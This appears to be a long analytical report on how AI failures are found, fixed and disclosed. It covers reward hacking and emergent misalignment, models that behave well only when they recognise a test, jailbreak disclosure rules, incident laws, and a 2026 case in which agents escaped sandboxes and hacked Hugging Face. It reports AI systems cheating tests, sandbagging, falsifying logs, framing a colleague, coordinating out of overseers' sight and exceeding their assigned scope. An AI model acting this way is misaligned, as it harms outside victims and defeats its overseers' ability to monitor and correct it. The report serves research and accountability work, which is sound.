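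Their method also assumes that the company finds out about successful attacks. Even if it does, it may have to deal with many types of attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them, which combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Google has a point about the long term, because a classifier that blocks one type of attack leaves the underlying model as vulnerable as before. But that is a poor reason to delay a classifier that could stop a known attack now.

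### Training bad behaviour out of a model

Screening users' requests does little to prevent misaligned behaviour, because the request may be harmless. Developers can restrict what an agent is able to do, but they usually have to train it further to change what it tends to do.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied a failure that began with cheating on programming tasks. The researchers used training documents or prompts to tell models about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on some of the company's real programming tasks that had these loopholes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) explains that models that learned to cheat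 then misbehaved in unrelated tests, and that some sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a much broader kind.

Anthropic's researchers tried several fixes, including ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this training eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. A company that tested the model only in conversations would have concluded that the fix had worked.

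The other fix, inoculation prompting, reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90%. During training, the developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but is less likely to learn to break rules in general. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the study with four openly available models. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One model framed a human colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of runs of one test, while another showed hardly any change. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that Golechha's team saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny did see a benefit when they trained a Llama model on 103 programming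 problems with incorrect tests. The inoculated models ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to expose weaknesses. The training seemed to work, because the model expressed this view when asked, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But the training made misalignment worse once the model learned to cheat. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had received no protection.

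Dubiński and colleagues found another way a fix can look more successful than it is. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations. This brought the rate close to zero on standard questions, but a small amount of misbehaviour remained with the code-like format.

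The cues can be hard to guess. In one case, researchers had inoculated models against a Hitler persona with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of these models later took on the persona when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A tester who didn't know how the developers had trained the model would have little reason to try that instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues worked on a small scale and didn't use reinforcement learning, so their rates may not apply to commercial models. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's method, misalignment in response to the original inoculation prompt was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when they trained it on another model's answers. Their results still give developers good reason to include cues from the faulty training data when they test a fix.

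### A better model, or one that recognises the test

A model may also behave well in a test because it can tell that it is in one. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and s its rate in the others. The tester measures

m = ar + (1 − a)s.

If real work rarely looks like a test, the failure rate that matters to users is the rate on tests the model doesn't recognise as tests. Suppose that before training, a model recognises 20% of tests, and fails 2% of those and 20% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is then 16.4%. After training, the measured rate is 2.9%. The training may have reduced the failure rate on unrecognised tests to about 3%, which would be a great improvement. But the measured rate would also be 2.9% if the model still failed 20% of unrecognised tests and now recognised 95% of all tests. Evaluators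 can't tell from the measured rate alone which of these happened.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research encountered this problem in their September 2025 study of training models to avoid covert actions. Their tests gave a model a reason and a chance to deceive people. In one, the model had recorded values above a permitted limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it learned that a high score on a test would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose.

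*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) notes that training against such behaviour only partly prevents it. The models in OpenAI and Apollo's study often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. When the researchers intervened to remove this awareness, misbehaviour reliably increased, so at least some of the good behaviour depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

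In March 2026, OpenAI published more detailed figures in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, comparing a version of its o3 model from before any safety training with the released version. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, beyond what the scenario describes.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
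|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Answering badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The model improved greatly on the log test, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about being scored. Results on the other test got worse between the same two versions, so the improvement didn't extend to every kind of deception.

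OpenAI warns that training the model not to mention tests might only teach it to avoid detection, in which case developers would lose one of their few ways to notice the problem. Training can also widen the gap between observed and unobserved behaviour. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a model to study this, and the gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance with a rule grew from 1–18 to 43–95 percentage points.

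Developers can try to estimate s more directly by suppressing a model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Anthropic did this with a model that had shown almost no misalignment in its evaluations, and misbehaviour increased. Suppressing that activity could also affect other parts of the model's reasoning, so the increase is a warning sign but not an exact measure of how the model would behave in real use.

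Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured how often a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 said, without being asked, that it might be in a test. The model was occasionally unsure whether it was being tested but rarely certain that it was. This makes its good behaviour in such tests more informative, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

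In *Cheating agent*, the company can change the permissions on a file of test answers and confirm within minutes that the agent can't open it. If the company also retrains the agent to stop cheating, it will need much more evidence that this worked. It should test the agent on tasks that resemble the one where it first cheated, and check samples of real work that the agent had no reason to expect anyone to examine.

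## Who is told about a failure, and when

When a company can fix a flaw within weeks, whoever found it can usually publish the details soon after the fix with little danger. Many AI failures have no complete fix, so it is harder to decide whom to tell and how soon. The three professions handle this decision differently.

### Three habits of disclosure

Security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, in which a limited embargo gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and the threat of publication discourages delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that researchers could traditionally privately warn other affected companies during the embargo.

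Trust and safety teams publish totals, such as the number of accounts they banned, but keep their detection rules private. If a company announced that it investigates any account sending more than 50 near-identical messages an hour, spammers would stay under that limit. Teams also withhold the individual cases behind the totals because they contain users' private conversations.

The drawback is that outsiders can check very little. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives Facebook's moderation as an example. The moderation rules are so intricate that an outsider may mistake an ordinary error for a defect in the whole system. Facebook can also reject a valid complaint by saying its system is working within normal limits, which nobody outside the company can verify.

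Alignment researchers at AI companies publish many of their findings in risk reports and in shorter system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how it behaved in tests. Often only the developer can run the model before release, and there may be no patch for a bad tendency whose release would set a date for disclosure. The developer therefore chooses when to publish, and may do so long after its staff first saw the behaviour.

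Companies also redact some of these documents. They can have good reasons, since describing the gaps in a monitoring system could help an intruder, but a redaction can also spare a company embarrassment. Even outside reviewers may depend on the company's consent. Anthropic, for instance, could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report.

A reader of a security advisory can often repeat the attack on an old copy of the software. Cattell and colleagues point out that this rarely works with AI, because most companies run their models themselves and don't make version changes obvious to users. Once a company fixes a problem, outsiders can no longer reproduce it.

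### The case that jailbreak disclosure is broken

Most companies' vulnerability programmes exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this leaves a researcher who finds a dangerous one with nowhere safe to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic run special bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement before they can take part.

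Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement restricts disclosure of "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these restrictions are indefinite, so a researcher may never be free to describe a flaw, even after the company has fixed it. It is also unclear whether they may warn another company that its model has the same flaw.

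The companies grade the reports themselves, often using criteria that researchers can't see. A jailbreak that one developer puts in its top category might be one that another considers minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They also cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

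One of their examples is xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which asks people to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

This is a single report, described by the person who sent it, and the company may have acted on it without replying. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether to keep waiting or to warn someone else. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has personal contacts at several developers and still finds the process uneven. The developers listen, but they dispute severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee action.

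Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation looks for them, so both have an interest in proposals that would bring jailbreak researchers credit and payment. But Anthropic's practice supports part of their case. Its channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but it is open to anyone and requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

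Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government forced Fable off the market. The subject may also matter, because defenders can use the details of a hacking technique to repair software, while few people outside the AI companies could do anything useful with a method for extracting weapons instructions.

### The case for keeping quiet

A jailbreak is easier to misuse than most software vulnerabilities. Someone who reads about a vulnerability may have to write a working attack, but a jailbreak is often a piece of text that anyone can copy. Schneier's curve of danger would therefore jump on the day of publication. A later fix can't take back instructions that a user has already obtained. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak openly before companies have fixed it.

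The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* calls such flaws "transferable" and notes that they can make it riskier to report a flaw before it is fixed. Suppose a jailbreak works on ten companies' models, and each company has an independent 90% chance of fixing it before the embargo ends. The probability that all ten will have fixed it by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A researcher who told only one company would probably leave the other nine exposed. But if the researcher told all ten, and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

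These are good reasons for an embargo but weaker reasons for permanent silence. A company could argue that even a "resolved" jailbreak may help someone find another, since a new classifier doesn't change the underlying model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. A skilled reader might still learn something from a general description, but the public would find out that the safeguard had failed.

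### Proposals for a better system

Cattell and colleagues want a counterpart to coordinated vulnerability disclosure that also covers problems such as bias. They count "unexpected model behavior" as a flaw if it falls outside what the designers meant the model to do. The developer would publish a statement of what the model is for, and an independent panel would settle disputes about whether a report describes a flaw.

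Such disputes are likely because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter let one unwanted message through has little use, but a report of an easy way to get any message through is valuable. Some failures are unacceptable even once, and others matter only in large numbers. A developer could also escape criticism by defining the model's purpose narrowly, so the proposal lets the scope expand to common uses the developer hadn't foreseen. *Distressed user* could then count as a flaw even in a chatbot that its developer intended for office work.

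Longpre and Appel present the recommendations of a 2025 paper with 34 authors, which pays more attention to the people who find flaws. Terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which can deter honest research. The paper therefore offers wording companies could use to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It also proposes a standard report, which would include how to reproduce a flaw and how often the bad output appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, including app makers and the sites that host models, and set a publication date.

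*From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published with the NCSC on 2 September 2025, considers how developers could invite reports of ways past a model's safeguards. Professional Security notes that it covers both bounty programmes and disclosure programmes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

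Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to take more of the decisions away from developers. They want an independent clearing house to accept jailbreaks all year, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish how long each fix took. Until the clearing house exists, they want developers to publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert.

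| Proposal | What people could report | Who would judge the report | When the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell and colleagues | Behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope | The developer, with an independent panel for disputes | After the developer has had time to respond |
| Longpre and Appel | Security, safety and trustworthiness flaws | The affected companies, after a central body has sorted the reports | After a delay set by the central body |
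| The two British agencies | Ways past a safeguard | The developer | Left open |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Jailbreaks | An independent clearing house | After a limited embargo |

An independent judge would help most in deciding how severe a failure is, which researchers and developers dispute. But developers would still have to cooperate, because only they can change the model.

### What FLARE-AI does and who receives its reports

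Some of the people behind the 2025 paper have since built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Most systems collected the model's name but had no standard field for its exact version or how the person had accessed it. Developers need both details to find the fault.

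Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and incident. Reporters say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the site then shows only the questions that apply, so someone outside the field can report a problem without deciding whether it belongs to "safety" or "security". A third question identifies child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence, and the site directs those reporters to the proper authorities. Other reporters need to fill in only six fields before they download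 the report and choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing a collection of unfixed flaws.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the tool on 1 July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Anyone could use it to write a report and find out who should see it, but they had to send the report to most recipients themselves. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the tool as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

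FLARE-AI's most useful feature may be its link to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC's staff can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue a CVE number. This process would suit *Leaked files*, but even a good report of a chatbot encouraging self-harm would probably not qualify for a CVE number.

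According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people have had to use a new, separate platform since 17 November to report vulnerabilities to CISA, a US government agency.

### METR's list of 44 incidents

FLARE-AI would also accept a report about an agent that misbehaved with no attacker involved. But outsiders rarely see such behaviour when it happens inside the companies that build the models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, from several sources, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception.

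Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. It may not catch every future case. An October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates*, on AI systems that "could cover up misbehavior", recommends protecting monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

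METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count may be higher only because it published more detail, so the difference isn't good evidence that its models misbehave more often than OpenAI's. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

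The list is therefore good evidence that agents do these things, but poor evidence of how often they do them or whose agents are worst. It also shows how a company that voluntarily describes its failures in detail can look worse than one that says nothing. Software vendors have less control over such comparisons because outsiders can examine their products and publish what they find.

### METR's call for independent investigations

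On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI reported that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead the investigations into the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

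*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post about investigating AI failures, says that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for a cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

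The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For a more thorough inquiry, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR soon got some of this access. According to its account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They focused on the agents' behaviour during one week in July. Earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

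A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. The criticism is fair by the standard of METR's own proposal, but the investigation still let outsiders check part of an account that would otherwise have depended entirely on OpenAI.

People whose systems a model has entered need to know immediately so that they can look for damage, even if explaining the model's behaviour could take months. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) reports that after intrusions by Claude during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic contacted two affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach a third.

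### What the law makes reportable

Governments have begun to require some reports. California's law, SB 53, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

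- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" results in harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
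- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

Only the deception clause applies before anyone has been harmed. Here California has adopted the alignment researchers' view that a model's behaviour can be a failure in itself. A company whose model weights are stolen must report the theft as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed.

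The deception clause is narrow, though. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so the simulated blackmail in Anthropic's tests wouldn't count. The deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Most of the incidents on METR's list would probably not qualify.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories, including deception by a model, in almost the same words. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Both states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident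 poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. Suppose an agent has switched off a monitor, and its developer needs a month to find out whether this was deception or a mistake. In California the company could argue that it hasn't yet discovered a reportable incident. In New York it would have to report as soon as the evidence supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred, even if the investigation was unfinished.

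The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention deception, so a deceptive act would count only if it led to one of these harms before the developer caught it.

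Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice for these models asks for reports "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

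Under the American laws, officials will learn much more than the public. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish anonymised totals each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. California's legislature justified the secrecy by saying the reports could contain information that threatens public safety. This resembles the trust and safety habit of publishing totals, except that a government agency can see the cases behind them.

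Under SB 53, developers also may not stop employees who deal with critical safety risks from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. This protection doesn't cover outside researchers who have signed a bounty programme's nondisclosure agreement.

### Who would hear about the four cases

A researcher who found the weakness in *Leaked files* would tell the assistant's maker, wait for a fix, and then publish the finding. The employee's company might not learn that its documents had leaked unless somebody searched the logs. Neither state's law would require a report, because a leak of private documents is not one of the four kinds of incident.

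For *Dangerous answer*, disclosure depends on the subject of the request. Someone who reported a hacking jailbreak in Fable 5 could eventually publish it, but a researcher who reported a biological weapons jailbreak through a bounty programme might never be allowed to discuss it. If an attacker used either jailbreak, the developer would have to tell California only if the attack caused catastrophic harm.

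*Distressed user* would probably reach the public as one case counted in a total, if the company noticed the conversation at all. The European definition fits this case best because it includes serious harm to a person's health, even when an AI system causes it indirectly. But the company would have to report the case only if the act's rules covered its chatbot or the model behind it.

The customer in *Cheating agent* might complain to the developer, who might mention similar behaviour in the next system card. Neither American law would require a report, even if the agent had lied to the customer, because the deception clause covers only deception aimed at the developer's controls. If the same agent were working inside the developer's laboratory and deceived staff to get round their monitoring, the developer might have to report it, provided the incident showed a materially higher risk of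 catastrophe.

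## One event under three readings: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, something like *Cheating agent* happened inside OpenAI, on a much larger scale and with a real victim. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access that could install software from an internal service.

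Agents got out of the sandboxes and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

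The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already worked out the right flag by cheating. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### From "security incident" to "warning shot"

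Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system" and said the company didn't know which model was behind it. By then the company had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and gone to the police. It did all this without knowing what the attacker was or what it was for, which supports the security researchers' claim that a victim can confirm a breach and repair the damage without a theory of the model.

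On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It called the event a "security incident" in the headline and "an unprecedented cyber incident" in the text. Most of the first remedies were security measures, such as stricter infrastructure controls and a joint forensic investigation, though OpenAI also said it needed to strengthen its model's alignment.

The full reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report was 91.

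New evidence explains some of the change in wording, since OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary and had since searched its training records. But each description also points to a different problem. Calling the event a security incident suggests that a vulnerability needs fixing, while calling the model misaligned suggests that its training needs to change. Calling the event a warning shot for the world suggests that the whole industry has a problem, which is probably true but is also a more comfortable message for the company whose agents caused the incident.

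OpenAI didn't have to disclose the incident because, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the thresholds in California's and New York's laws were too high to cover it. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the later change.

### The containment reading

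Some security specialists saw the escape as evidence about OpenAI's sandboxes more than about its models. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison (2026), believed an openly available model from 2025 could do the same with suitable tools. He said the escape was surprising only "because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has audited safety systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, which are often physically cut off from the internet. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed because it was connected to a software service. Zack Korman, whose company sells tools for overseeing agents, said it was "irresponsible" to run a hacking test without careful monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance argued more broadly that nobody can list everything a model might try,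 so defenders should control what it can do and enforce those controls from outside the model.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

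OpenAI had taken steps to contain the agents, though. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, it ran each sandbox in a small virtual machine, which isolates software more strongly than an ordinary container, and one of its engineers had publicly described a similar risk on 1 July. The agents got past these defences by combining previously unknown weaknesses. The number of agents made this more likely. If 20,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one succeeded, and that agent could then share its method with the others on a message board.

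The company had also tried the usual security remedy a few days earlier, and by the standards of incident response it did so competently. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had knocked out the software service, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness, and OpenAI reported it to the vendor. Rebuilding the service happened to erase an earlier message board.

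But the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand the implications of agents cooperating. They dealt with the damage to the service without finding out why agents kept attacking it. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

This is strong evidence against relying on patches alone, but it doesn't refute Khlaaf, who wanted a test environment with no outside connection. An air gap would very probably have protected Hugging Face in July, but it is much less useful when an agent's job requires the web. In an unrelated training run in May, OpenAI gave agents controlled web access, and some used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

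An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company always tries to patch such escapes, but that patching everything "a creative AI can do" is impossible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers similarly doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The alignment reading

For alignment researchers, the more important failure is that the agents tried to cross the boundary, and a good boundary would have hidden that. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Booth the incident was a wake-up call about both loss of control and security at the leading companies. He asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. The OpenAI employee said the company trains models to do "whatever it takes" to finish a task, and that it was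 "nowhere near" solving the misalignment this can cause.

The agents had been assigned to hack something, and Common Dreams wrote that they were essentially just doing their assignment. But nobody had asked them to attack a real company, and each was instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

Several agents wrote as much before they went ahead. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added "Yet goal solution". Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. Others declined, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." These notes make it hard to argue that the instructions were too vague for the models to apply.

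OpenAI found a possible cause in its training records. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files, probed network settings, tested the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. Training then reinforced this kind of cheating, and OpenAI believes this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests.

The choice of tasks mattered too. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved, since (0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. An agent given one of those tasks could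 only cheat or give up, and the agents rarely gave up.

Researchers revised the scenario in Anthropic's blackmail study until models misbehaved, but they did not do that here. The conditions were still unusual because the agents had been assigned to hack and many safeguards were off, so the incident doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do anything similar. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside findings, adds that the agents put great effort into deceiving the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

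In one episode, an agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. In its reasoning, the first agent treated the message as authorisation, and it continued. The assistant in *Leaked files* makes much the same mistake when it obeys a stranger's hidden text. A security researcher could reasonably call the "GO" message a prompt injection, and an alignment researcher could say that the agent had dropped its user's goal for another agent's.

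The two explanations are also causally connected. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed, so poor containment in training may have let agents earn rewards by cheating and helped teach the behaviour that broke through the containment in July. If so, it would be a mistake to treat containment and alignment as rival explanations.

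### The responsibility reading

Khlaaf accepts that the sandbox was weak, but she mainly objects to headlines about machines that had "gone rogue". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls the incident a story about OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices and accountability". She thinks talk of autonomy or intent benefits the company because it shifts the blame to the models and makes them look extremely powerful.

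Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes a related complaint about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilization and a conspiracy. She argues that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" can bring in assumptions about sentience and distract from human failures. She sees the real danger in inadequate safeguards and in describing commercial companies as neutral laboratories.

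The record contains many human decisions. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) count these among several missed chances. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

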